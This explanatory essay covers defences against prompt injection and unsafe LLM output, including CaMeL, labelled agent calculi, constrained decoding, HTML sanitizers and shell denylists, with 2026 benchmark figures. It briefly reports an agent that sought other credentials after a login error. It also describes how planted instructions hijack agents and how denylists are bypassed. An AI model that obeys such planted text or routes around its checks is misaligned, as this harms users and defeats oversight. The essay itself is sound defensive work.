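Training the model to produce safe output protects careless users much better than it stops malicious ones. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports from experiments in 2026 that further training can remove a model's learned refusals.

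## The case for limiting what the output can express

Outside checks and training both start with a model that can write anything. Some designers instead build the system so that the model can't write dangerous text, or so that text from untrusted sources can't influence which actions the system takes.

Suppose a customer-service chatbot needs to do only three things: link to the customer's last order, open the password settings and open the payment settings. The developer writes those actions in advance, and the model picks one by name. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) call this the action-selector pattern. A customer who manipulates the model can at most make it pick the wrong one of the three actions. The developer doesn't need to filter the output for scripts, because the model supplies none of the text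 on the page. The drawback is that the chatbot can't help with anything the developer didn't foresee.

### Blocking tokens as the model writes

Constrained decoding can enforce much richer formats than a list of three names. At each step, a model assigns a probability *p*(*t*) to every token *t* that could come next. The program that runs the model works out which tokens would keep the text within the required format, then replaces *p* with a new probability *q*:

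- *q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *Z* if the format allows *t*
- *q*(*t*) = 0 if it doesn't

Here *Z* is the sum of *p* over all allowed tokens. Dividing by *Z*, known as renormalising, makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. The program then picks a token using *q*, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position.

For example, a model is copying the price of a coffee from a receipt into a form, and the schema requires a number. Only four tokens are possible:

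| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed in a number? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| `4` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `5` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 |
| `$` | 0.10 | No | 0 |

The probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to 0.40, so the 4 gets 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 and the 5 gets 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. Without the mask, the model would most likely have started with a quotation mark, which would have turned the price into text that the next program may not accept.

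The result doesn't show how hard the mask had to push. If the model had given the 4 a probability of 0.003 and the 5 a probability of 0.001, with everything else on forbidden tokens, the new probabilities would still be 0.75 and 0.25. The form would contain a valid number that the model had almost no inclination to write. (A refusal in ordinary prose also breaks the format, so the mask can block that too.)

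The guarantee depends on the engine, the software that turns a schema into masks. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested six engines on thousands of real schemas in *JSONSchemaBench* and found that the best supported twice as many as the worst. The closed-source engines, from OpenAI and Google, supported the fewest, but their output nearly always complied with the schemas they accepted. Rejecting a schema is safer than accepting it and failing to enforce it, because the developer gets an error message instead of a false assurance. OpenAI warns that a response may not match the schema if the model refuses or reaches its length limit.

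### Valid structure, wrong content

Structural validity means an output fits its schema, and semantic validity means its content is right. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) measured the two separately for five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Four of the models sometimes broke the schema without constrained decoding, but all five produced structurally valid output on every task with it.

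Some of the content also improved. Two models had been writing the prices on a receipt as text, and once the mask forced them to write numbers, the numbers were correct. But another task called for a web search and an email, and the smallest model only ever requested the search. The schema required at least one action, so the incomplete answer passed. A different model got full marks for requesting both actions and filling in every field, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

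Larger models rarely make mistakes this crude. But the email passed because the schema required a string and the model supplied one, so a hostile message would have passed too.

Schemas are most useful for security when their fields allow few possible values. No matter how an attacker manipulates the model, a yes-or-no field can carry at most one bit of information and a choice among eight categories at most three, while a free-text field has no such limit.

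### Interfaces made of approved parts

A product that lets a model design forms or charts could have it write HTML and then try to remove anything dangerous. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) describes an alternative in which the model never writes HTML. A2UI is an open format for interfaces that AI agents generate. Each application has a catalog of components its developers have approved, such as cards, buttons and text fields, and an agent can only request components from it.

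To book a restaurant table, for instance, the agent might send a card containing a date picker, a time selector and a submit button. The message is a flat list of components that refer to one another by identifier to form a tree. The application uses its own code to draw each component. If the agent asks for a component that isn't in the catalog, the application has no code to draw it.

Google contrasts this with the older practice of sending HTML or JavaScript to run in a sandboxed frame, which it considers heavy and often visually out of place. On security, Google claims only that A2UI's catalog helps reduce the risk of interface injection. A2UI's website now presents options that include ready-made widgets, screens composed from the catalog, and generated code. The argument for the catalog applies only to the options in which the application supplies all the code.

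In an example from OpenAI's Structured Outputs documentation, the model generates a user profile form as a tree, and each element must be one of six types: div, button, header, section, field or form. The list has no script type, so the model can't create a script element. But each element also has a label and any number of attributes, and the schema accepts any string as a label, attribute name or attribute value.

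Some HTML attributes hold web addresses, and others hold code that the browser runs when, for example, the visitor clicks. If an application copies the attributes into a page unchanged, an output that fits the schema can still contain active content. The labels can also introduce active content if the application inserts them as markup.

A developer can close these gaps by listing the permitted attribute names in the schema, encoding the labels in the application, and having the model choose a link from a numbered list instead of writing an address. A2UI's catalog needs similar limits, because an image component that accepts any address could let an answer leak data through an image request, as Copilot's answers did in ReLeak.

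### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

An email assistant has to write free text, so a narrow schema won't do for everything it produces. Designers can still control which text affects which decisions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that follow it to different degrees:

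| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Word a request so that the model picks the wrong action |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads any outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get their own document misjudged |
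| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes outside text to models without tools | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion, such as a database query |

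In one of their examples, an agent has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email the information to the accounts department. If a single model reads all the files, an instruction planted in one of them could make the model send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done that anyway by sending a fake one.

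Planning first gives weaker protection. An agent that has committed to reading today's calendar and emailing it to the user's boss won't write to anyone else, whatever the calendar contains. But someone who sends the user a calendar invitation could still change what the boss reads.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is the best-known system of this kind. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how it works with an example in which a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at 3pm, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel.

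1. A privileged model, which sees the user's request but none of the messages, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address along with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
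4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it runs a security policy, a short function that looks at the action, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the action.

A stranger who posts in the channel might trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. The stranger can't add a step that deletes files, because the privileged model finished the program before the quarantined model read the post. The system needs a policy against recipients from untrusted sources to stop the message going to the wrong address.

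Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define the first of these protections, control-flow integrity, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* A system has it if every run stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside data may still determine which branch of the plan the system takes. If the plan is to accept an invitation when the calendar is free and decline it otherwise, a false calendar entry can cause a refusal, but it can't create a third option.

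The guarantee holds only if the user is honest and the plan is sound. If the privileged model misinterprets the request and writes a program that deletes the wrong branches of a codebase, the interpreter will run it. CaMeL protects against prompt injection but does little about mistakes the model makes without an attacker's influence.

It also doesn't extend beyond a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. An instruction planted in the database passed through two agents as harmless data. When the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, the third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The team fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately and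 having the interpreter enforce the separation. After that, no attack in their benchmark succeeded.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four settings (office work, Slack, banking and travel), with planted instructions meant to hijack them. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran it on 15 models with published weights, most of them small. Without a defense, 2,322 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. With CaMeL and its policies, 20 did, 17 of them on the same model.

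But the share of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, and CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens. Many small models couldn't write the programs CaMeL needs. With one of them, 68% of runs never had a working program.

On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate less for stronger models. The average drop was 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so these figures measure only the effect of planning in advance. Most of the failures came from tasks where the agent had to see some data before it could tell that another step was needed. An ordinary agent can add that step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in its program.

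The policies also reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It completed 66.7% of task runs with the policies off and 37.5% with them on. Some tasks require the agent to act on information from an untrusted file, which the policies forbid.

Xu and colleagues also tested Progent, a defense in which the agent's model writes a list of permitted actions for each task and code enforces it. Attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models, even though the rules blocked at least a quarter of the changes the agents tried to make.

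Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, takes the rules from the tools' schemas instead. The model commits to its actions before it reads any outside data. Code then allows an action only if the user's request contains the exact recipient, amount, file or web address. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 28.1% of the ordinary tasks, slightly more than with CaMeL. If the user writes "pay my landlord" without giving an account, CapLite has to ask for one. It also doesn't limit message text, so a planted instruction can still affect what an email says.

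### The LLMbda theorem

CaMeL's protection depends on its interpreter's records, which nobody has proved complete. Garby and colleagues found two ways confidential information could leak past the policies. The interpreter can miss a dependency when a program skips a branch, and its tracking doesn't cover the loop that retries failed programs.

The LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for writing agents in which every value carries a label. In the basic version, a label can contain two marks, "untrusted" and "secret". A value computed from other values gets all of their marks, so an amount from an untrusted invoice is still untrusted after it is converted from euros to dollars. The conversation with the model also has a label. Once the conversation includes a stranger's email, everything the model writes, including code, is marked untrusted. A tool for sending money can then reject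 a recipient with that mark.

The main theorem is about what the labels guarantee. Suppose two runs of a program are identical except for their untrusted data. Apart from whether the program finishes, nothing without the untrusted mark can depend on the difference. The same holds for secrets and public results. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, the theorem compares probabilities. If both runs always finish, every visible outcome has the same probability in both. If they sometimes don't, the theorem limits the difference:

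difference ≤ (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the chances that the first and second runs fail to finish, and the difference is half the sum of the gaps in probability between the two runs over all visible outcomes. If the failure chances are 2% and 4%, the difference is at most 3 percentage points.

The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof of the theorem and a proof that the interpreter follows the rules of the language. The theorem holds whatever the model writes, even if training has failed, but it assumes that the developer labels every source correctly and puts a check on every sensitive tool.

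Programs can also make exceptions with an instruction called *endorse*, which removes the untrusted mark from a value. An agent needs this if its user asks it to pay a bill described in a file. Endorsing a choice among a few fixed categories gives an attacker very little, but endorsing an account number can let the attacker take the whole payment. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data never weakens the protection of secrets. It does remove the protection against untrusted influence for the endorsed value.

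They built an agent called RANDORI in the language and compared it with CaMeL on the banking tasks. The table gives the share of task runs completed without an attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in the runs that finished.

| Agent | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
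| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| RANDORI | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 864 |
| RANDORI without endorsement | not tested | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward RANDORI, which enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. The percentages are also rough because there were only 16 different tasks. The last two rows still show that exceptions help the model complete more tasks, since MiMo-v2.5's completion rate was about ten percentage points lower without endorsement.

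Both successful attacks on RANDORI involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment specified in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues think no defense that tracks where data comes from could stop this, because the user had asked the agent to follow the file, and the real and false bills came from the same place. They note that CaMeL's original evaluation included a successful attack of the same kind.

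### Agents that need open-ended commands

A developer fixing a bug rarely knows the second command before seeing the result of the first. A coding agent works the same way. It runs the tests, reads the error, opens the file named in the error and tries something else. To write a complete plan in advance, the agent would have to anticipate every error.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely concede this objection. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models, and recommend building agents for specific applications instead. The safest design they suggest for a coding agent lets it see outside code and documentation only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most. The agent loses the explanations and examples, which are often the reason for opening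 the documentation.

Labels don't avoid the problem either. If the tests use a package that a stranger wrote, their output is untrusted, and so is every command the model writes after reading it. A shell that refused untrusted commands would stop the agent after its first test run. Endorsing each command would keep the agent going but give up the protection.

The objection is weaker for jobs that only seem to need a shell, such as sorting a folder of downloads into categories. An assistant with full shell access could follow instructions in a malicious file and run any command. In a design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer, a separate model reads each file and picks a category from a fixed list. A controller that never sees the contents then moves the file, so a malicious file can at worst end up in the wrong folder.

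A coding agent can use the same approach for part of its work. Publishing a release or deleting a branch on a shared server can be a typed action with a few checked fields, even if the agent needs to work freely inside the project folder. This helps only if the agent can't do the same things through its shell, so the shell must not have access to the server's passwords.

Plans also make some mistakes easier to catch, because software can examine a program before it runs. CaMeL checks one action at a time, so it may not detect a missing approval until the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues added a stage that first checks the whole program against rules such as "nobody disconnects a computer from the network without approval". If the program breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of the violation, and the model can revise the plan before any tool has run. A team could write a similar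 rule for deleting shared branches, but that rule wouldn't specify which branches the user meant.

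## Whether a filter can tell what text will do when it runs

CaMeL's interpreter can check a plan closely because its designers also chose the language the plan is written in. Browsers and shells long predate language models and accept a huge variety of text, so a filter in front of one has to predict what a different program will do with that text. The case for enforcing safety outside the model depends on that prediction being reliable, but supporters of training reply that the text alone is often not enough to make it.

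No filter can be perfect for arbitrary programs. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it would ever delete a file. If we took a program that deletes nothing and added a last line that deletes a file, the new program would delete a file exactly when the original part finished. The checker's verdict would therefore show whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. Any filter for arbitrary programs must therefore sometimes miss a danger, block something harmless or fail to reach a verdict.

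The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that classifies a limited set of texts correctly and blocks everything else. HTML sanitizers also have an easier job than the one the theorem describes, because they only have to predict whether the browser will treat any of the text as a script, not what that script would do.

### How a sanitizer cleans HTML

An application that only needs to display words can use output encoding. Sanitizers are for applications that want to keep some of the markup, such as bold text, lists and tables, and remove the rest. Braun, in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, breaks down what happens when a website uses a typical sanitizer library. Braun works on browser security at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and co-wrote the specification for a sanitizer inside the browser. With a library, the process goes roughly like this:

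1. The sanitizer parses the text into a tree of elements.
2. It goes through the tree and removes whatever its rules don't allow.
3. It writes the remaining tree back out as text.
4. The browser parses that text into a new tree and inserts it into the page.

The visitor's browser parses the sanitizer's output again, and the resulting tree doesn't always match the one the sanitizer checked, even for harmless HTML. If the two always matched, the extra parse would only waste a little time.

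For example, a `<pre>` element displays text with its original spacing, except that HTML parsers ignore a line break directly after the `<pre>` tag. Suppose a model puts a poem in a `<pre>` element and starts it with two line breaks. The sanitizer's parser drops the first, and the sanitizer writes the element back out with only the second. The browser's parser then drops that one too, so the poem loses its blank first line even though none of the sanitizer's filtering rules removed it.

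How a browser parses HTML also depends on the surrounding element. It turns `<td>40</td>` into a cell inside a table row, but ignores the tags and displays only 40 inside an ordinary block of text. Braun points out that most sanitizers parse the text as if it were going into a new document, while the browser parses it for the element where the application inserts it.

Sanitizers that run on a website's server have a further problem because they use their own parser instead of the browser's. Browsers repair malformed HTML, so a page with a forgotten closing tag still displays properly. A server-side sanitizer would have to make every repair exactly as the browser does.

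When a sanitizer's parse tree differs from the browser's, the sanitizer may classify something as plain text that the browser will run as a script. It can also make harmless markup dangerous by parsing it wrongly and writing out a slightly different version, which the browser reads as active content. Security researchers call this mutation XSS.

Klein and Johns (2024), in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, measured how common these parser mismatches are. They built a generator of hard-to-parse HTML fragments and used it to test 11 server-side sanitizers across five programming languages. They automatically bypassed nine of the sanitizers, and all 11 removed harmless markup.

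The abstract of *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, a 2024 Black Hat Europe talk on this research, describes server-side sanitization as "inherently broken". That seems slightly too strong, since the generator didn't defeat two of the sanitizers, though someone might still find a way. The fragments were also deliberately awkward, and a model answering a good-faith question will seldom write anything like them. The result matters most for products such as Lena, where an attacker can influence what the model writes.

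### Sanitizers that developers write themselves

Many websites don't use a library. *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild*, an earlier study by Klein, Barber and colleagues, examined the 20,000 most popular websites. The researchers used a modified Firefox to record what each site's JavaScript did to text from web addresses before inserting it into the page or running it. They found 705 different sanitizers on 1,415 domains. About 88 of the sanitizers (12.5%) were insecure, and the researchers' software automatically produced a working attack on just over half of those. Insecure sanitizers appeared on both the most popular and the less popular sites.

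The failure rates of 12.5% and nine out of 11 are not directly comparable because the two studies tested different jobs. Klein and colleagues judged each hand-written sanitizer only in the place where the website used it. If the text always landed between single quotation marks, for instance, the sanitizer could be secure just by encoding single quotation marks. Most of these sanitizers would not stop an attack if a developer reused them in a slightly different place. The libraries that Klein and Johns tested had the harder task of letting some HTML through while stopping the rest.

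Hand-written sanitizers often search for patterns in the text without parsing it into a tree. Klein and colleagues consider this unreliable, partly because HTML is complicated and partly because browsers accept so much malformed HTML. Browser makers also used to include pattern-based filters against XSS, but dropped them after researchers showed they were unreliable.

### One parse instead of two

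Braun originally wanted the browser's own sanitizer to work like a library, taking in text and returning cleaned text, but that version never shipped. The browser would still have to parse the cleaned text again, and a developer could insert it in a different context from the one it was cleaned for.

The version that browsers adopted is `setHTML`, a method that returns nothing. The application calls it on the element it wants to fill, such as a chat bubble. The browser parses the text for that element, removes the forbidden parts from the resulting tree and puts the same tree into the page. It never turns the tree back into text between the check and the display, so no second parse can produce a different result.

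According to *Element*, a page in MDN's widely used reference for web developers, `setHTML` always removes script elements, frames, embedded objects and event handlers (attributes that contain code), even if the developer's settings allow them. A developer can therefore make the filter stricter or let more formatting through, but can't accidentally permit scripts.

Unlike output encoding, `setHTML` depends on a list of dangerous elements, which browser makers have to keep up to date. They would also be the ones to introduce any new kind of element, whereas the maintainers of a sanitizer library have to keep up with changes that others make.

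The protection applies only to the element on which the application calls `setHTML`. MDN warns that developers can undo it by reading the element's contents as text and inserting them elsewhere without `setHTML`. A chat application might do this when it copies a cleaned answer into a preview panel. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* recommends combining the method with Trusted Types, a browser feature that controls how a page may insert HTML. A strict policy can permit `setHTML` and block unsafe methods. This helps with the recurring problem of making sure every output is checked, at least within the page.

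The guarantee also covers only scripts. In an example from Mozilla, the default settings remove an image and the code attached to it. A developer whose chatbot needs pictures can allow images again, and the browser will still strip any attached code. But an ordinary image request can carry data to an outside server without running a script, as happened with Copilot in ReLeak. The developer would need another rule to stop that, such as a content security policy that limits where images may come from.

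Firefox 148 was the first browser to ship the standardized method, in February 2026. Chrome 146 followed in March (Chrome for Developers, 2026). The support table in web.dev's *New to the web platform in February* (2026) also lists Edge 146, but shows no support in Safari. *Implement Sanitizer API* (Lee, 2025) is a December 2025 request to add the method to WebKit, Safari's engine. MDN still labels the method as having limited availability because it doesn't work in some of the most widely used browsers.

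For Safari visitors, a website can therefore either use a library and accept the second parse, or encode the answer and lose the formatting. Encoding is the safer choice for a support chatbot, where customers can manage without bold text.

### Deny, allow, ask

A shell filter has a much harder job than one that checks a page's structure for scripts, because it has to predict a command's effects, such as whether it will delete something important. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that agents that work through a shell usually compare each command with lists before running it. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode all do this, with some differences in detail.

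| Tier | Typical contents | What happens to the command |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Deleting files, revealing passwords | The agent's program rejects it |
| Allow | Reading an ordinary file | It runs at once |
| Ask | Everything on neither list | The user or another model decides |

Deny rules are checked first, so a command that matches both a deny rule and an allow rule doesn't run. Users can usually edit the deny and allow lists, and some agents let them move a command from "ask" to "allow" during a session so they aren't asked about it again.

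The rules are mostly patterns, such as "any command that begins with these letters". They match a command's wording, but the user cares about what the command does. One GitHub project had six rules to stop its agent from displaying the project's settings files, which often include passwords. Each rule blocked one common program for displaying text. But Linux has many other programs that can display a file, and the list permitted all of them.

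### What Chen and Lin measured

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub to find out how many fully blocked what they were meant to block. Of the lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. Together they contained 13,332 rules.

They couldn't interview every developer, so they inferred each list's aims from its rules. If a list blocked at least one command that deletes a certain file, they assumed its author wanted to stop the agent from deleting that file. The list failed if any other single command could delete the file and no rule blocked it.

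Suppose four out of five lists have a rule against some way of deleting files, but three of those four leave another way open. The failure rate for deletion is then 75%. The fifth list doesn't count, because its author may have had no objection to deletion.

Chen and Lin calculated this rate for seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions, and changing the owner or group. The rates ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%. Each rate covers only the lists that tried to block that operation, so the range doesn't measure uncertainty about one overall rate.

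To find the gaps, Chen and Lin gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the documentation of the commands on a standard Debian Linux system and asked it to propose file operations each command could perform. Software then ran every proposal in a sandbox and checked the resulting files and output, counting a command only if it had performed the proposed operation. The model probably overlooked some commands, so Chen and Lin regard their failure rates as lower bounds.

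The failure rates could be too high because the researchers inferred what each list's author wanted to block. A developer who forbids one drastic form of deletion may be happy to allow milder forms, but the study would still record a failure. The rates measure how often a list leaves another route to an operation it partly blocks, which is often, but not always, what its author wanted to prevent.

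Lists from popular projects (those with at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) had the lowest failure rate for four of the seven operations. But only 11 lists came from such projects, and the failure rate was at least 44% for every group of projects and every operation. The choice of agent made little difference, and failure rates stayed above 46% for all three.

### Who gets past a denylist

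Chen and Lin assume an attacker who can't type into the shell directly but has used prompt injection to control which commands the agent proposes. The attacker has also read the denylist, which is realistic because many projects publish theirs with their code. They also assume that the matching software has no bugs and that the shell runs whatever the list lets through, so every failure they report comes from the contents of the list.

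Against this attacker, a list that blocks 50 ways of deleting a file but misses one is hardly better than a list that misses 20, because the attacker only needs one gap and can look up what is missing.

An agent that makes a mistake will usually pick the most common command for the job, which is also the one the denylist's author most likely thought of. Because the agent isn't looking for gaps in the list, even a short denylist can prevent many accidents, though it fails Chen and Lin's test. It's less clear whether a denylist would stop an agent that oversteps its task. Anthropic's log includes an agent that responded to a login error by looking for other credentials, and an agent like that might respond to a blocked command by trying a different one.

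### Repairing a denylist

Chen and Lin also counted how many commands an author would have to add to close the gaps. The table gives the number for each operation on their Debian system.

| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
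| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

Blocking changes to permissions takes three more commands on average, which anyone could manage. Reading is at the other extreme, because so many programs read files as part of some other job. To close every gap in every operation that a list partly blocks, an author would need to add 180 commands on average and 603 in the worst case. (The average is lower than the 217 for reading alone because not every list restricts reading.)

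These additions would be tedious to write by hand, but software could generate them. Chen and Lin's whole evaluation took three hours and $25 worth of model use, so an agent's developer could afford to produce long lists this way. But the lists would cover only one fresh Debian system. A working developer's machine has more software on it, and each new program could open another gap.

The researchers tested three explanations for why list authors miss so many commands. One was that the authors don't know about them, and the data supported this. Commands that fewer Debian users had installed were generally more likely to get past the lists.

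Another explanation was that list authors deliberately leave out versatile commands because agents need them for legitimate work. Commands that could perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. Chen and Lin take this as confirmation, but it is fairly weak evidence of intent. A command that can both read and delete files can get past lists aimed at either operation, so it would have a higher count even if no list author had considered it.

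The researchers concluded that the missing commands do not have obscure abilities. Among commands whose short everyday guide mentioned an operation, 40.1% got past lists meant to block that operation, compared with 5.7% of the other commands. People writing these lists could have found many of the gaps by reading ordinary documentation, if they had had time to read it for hundreds of programs.

Chen and Lin conclude that a fixed list of forbidden commands isn't adequate as an agent's main protection. They studied only files, and left out network connections because testing them would have needed a much more elaborate setup. Their conclusion probably holds for network access too, since many programs can open a connection.

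### Checking what will actually run

A filter is more reliable when it interprets text the same way as the program that runs it, and the surest way to achieve that is to interpret the text only once. `setHTML` does this for web pages. An agent's program can often do it for commands by running them without a shell.

Suppose an agent uses a version-control tool to record a change with the description `fix a<b`. If the agent's program pastes the description into a shell command without quotation marks, the shell acts on the `<` instead of passing it to the tool. The program can avoid this by having the operating system start the tool directly, with the description as a separate argument. No shell parses the description, so the tool receives exactly the seven characters that the model wrote, much as a database receives a value through a parameterised query. A filter can then check the same arguments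 that the tool will receive.

Working without a shell is somewhat less convenient, though. Developers use shells because one line can send one program's output to another, or apply a command to every file whose name fits a pattern. An agent without one needs several steps or a purpose-built tool to do the same.

Even a filter that parses `rm -r build` correctly still can't tell the routine cleanup from the disaster.

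### Permitting a small known set

With an allowlist, nobody has to find hundreds of dangerous commands, and a newly installed program goes to the ask tier until somebody approves it. A denylist would permit that program until somebody added a rule against it.

Programs that do many things are also hard to allow safely by name. A developer might allow every command that starts with `git` so that the agent can look at a project's history, but that would also let the agent delete branches. A good allowlist entry specifies the whole command, including its arguments.

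For some programs, even the complete command gives a filter little information about what will run. A test runner executes whatever code the project's tests contain, and a coding agent often writes those tests. Allowing the test runner therefore means allowing almost any code, and the lists can't restrict what that code does.

Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, including programming-language interpreters and other shells. It sends these commands to the classifier even if the user's own allowlist permits them. Chen and Lin found by experiment that this list, too, was incomplete. A command missing from it could skip the classifier if the user's allowlist permits it. They reported the problem to Anthropic, which was still reviewing it when they wrote their paper.

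The built-in list is a denylist, since it tries to name every command that needs extra attention. An allowlist would instead send every command to the classifier except a few that Anthropic has examined. That would close the gap, but the agent would wait for the classifier more often.

### When the text doesn't contain the answer

Build scripts often contain lines such as `rm -r "$OUT"`, which deletes the folder named in the variable OUT. A filter that receives only this line can't determine which folder the shell will delete, because that depends on what earlier commands stored in OUT. The developer who lost a 700 GB home directory to a variable collision had a similar problem.

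A denylist allows such a line by default because nothing in it matches a deny rule. A more careful filter would block the command, or send it to a person or another model with the variable's current value. Similarly, if an HTML sanitizer can't parse a fragment without guessing, it can encode the whole fragment and display it as text.

The drawback of this approach is that uncertainty leads to delays or lost formatting. All 11 sanitizers in Klein and Johns's test removed harmless markup, and `setHTML` removes every script, including those that make an interactive chart work. A company that sells such charts would have to draw them with its own code, or run the model's scripts in an isolated frame instead of sanitizing them.

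Broad rules for shell commands block legitimate work too. To protect a file of passwords, a developer could forbid any command that contains the file's name. But that would also block the command that adds the file to Git's ignore list, a standard way to keep passwords out of a published project. Chen and Lin argue that people who write lists of forbidden commands keep them short partly to avoid blocking useful work, but they didn't measure how much a complete list would block.

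The main drawback of an allowlist is the number of commands it sends to the ask tier, where the user has to approve them. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands in an afternoon. If the allowlist covers 95% of them, the user has to answer 10 requests. If the developer excludes test runners and package installers because they are too powerful to allow automatically, coverage might fall to 70%, leaving the user with 60. People facing that many requests tend to approve them without much thought. A classifier can answer in the user's place, but then the hardest decisions depend on trained behaviour again.

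## How well trained behaviour holds under attack

Safety depends on trained behaviour whenever a filter passes a hard case to a classifier or an agent reads a page that a stranger wrote. Developers measure this behaviour closely, and their results improved a lot during 2026. Supporters of training and of outside enforcement can mostly agree on these results, but they disagree about what a developer can promise based on them.

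### Learning whose instructions count

A model receives one long sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each message starts and its source, such as the application's developer, the user or a tool. The model processes these markers like any other tokens, so it has to learn in training to treat messages differently according to their source.

Developers first rank the sources of instructions, typically with the company that trained the model first, then the company that built the application, then the user. Text from tools has no authority and counts only as information. The developers then collect conversations in which these sources conflict. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The right response is a summary, perhaps with a warning about the instruction. Training makes such responses more likely and forwarding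 less likely.

The training data also needs cases where the model should follow instructions in a file. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following its manual, the agent has to follow text that a stranger wrote. A model trained only on attacks might learn to ignore manuals. The model therefore has to learn to judge what the user meant to delegate, and it can err by following too many instructions or too few. Both successful attacks on RANDORI, the labelled agent that Garby and colleagues built, exploited this kind of delegation.

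People can think of only so many attacks, so developers also use models to invent them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI rewarded for finding attacks. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which models improve by competing. Attacks that work can then become new training examples.

### Injection rates in 2026

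According to TechRepublic, OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, from indirect attacks, which are prompt injection in the narrower sense.

The table lists figures for Anthropic's models beside OpenAI's. The Anthropic figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which draws on the system card for Claude Opus 5, and from a review of the Claude Fable 5 system card by Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency.

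| Model | Where the attack arrives | Attacker's budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding tasks | 200 adaptive attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Web pages in a browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Material from tools, such as emails and files | Attacks across OpenAI's test environments | 3.77% |
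| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | The user's own messages | Attacks written by GPT-Red | 0.05% |

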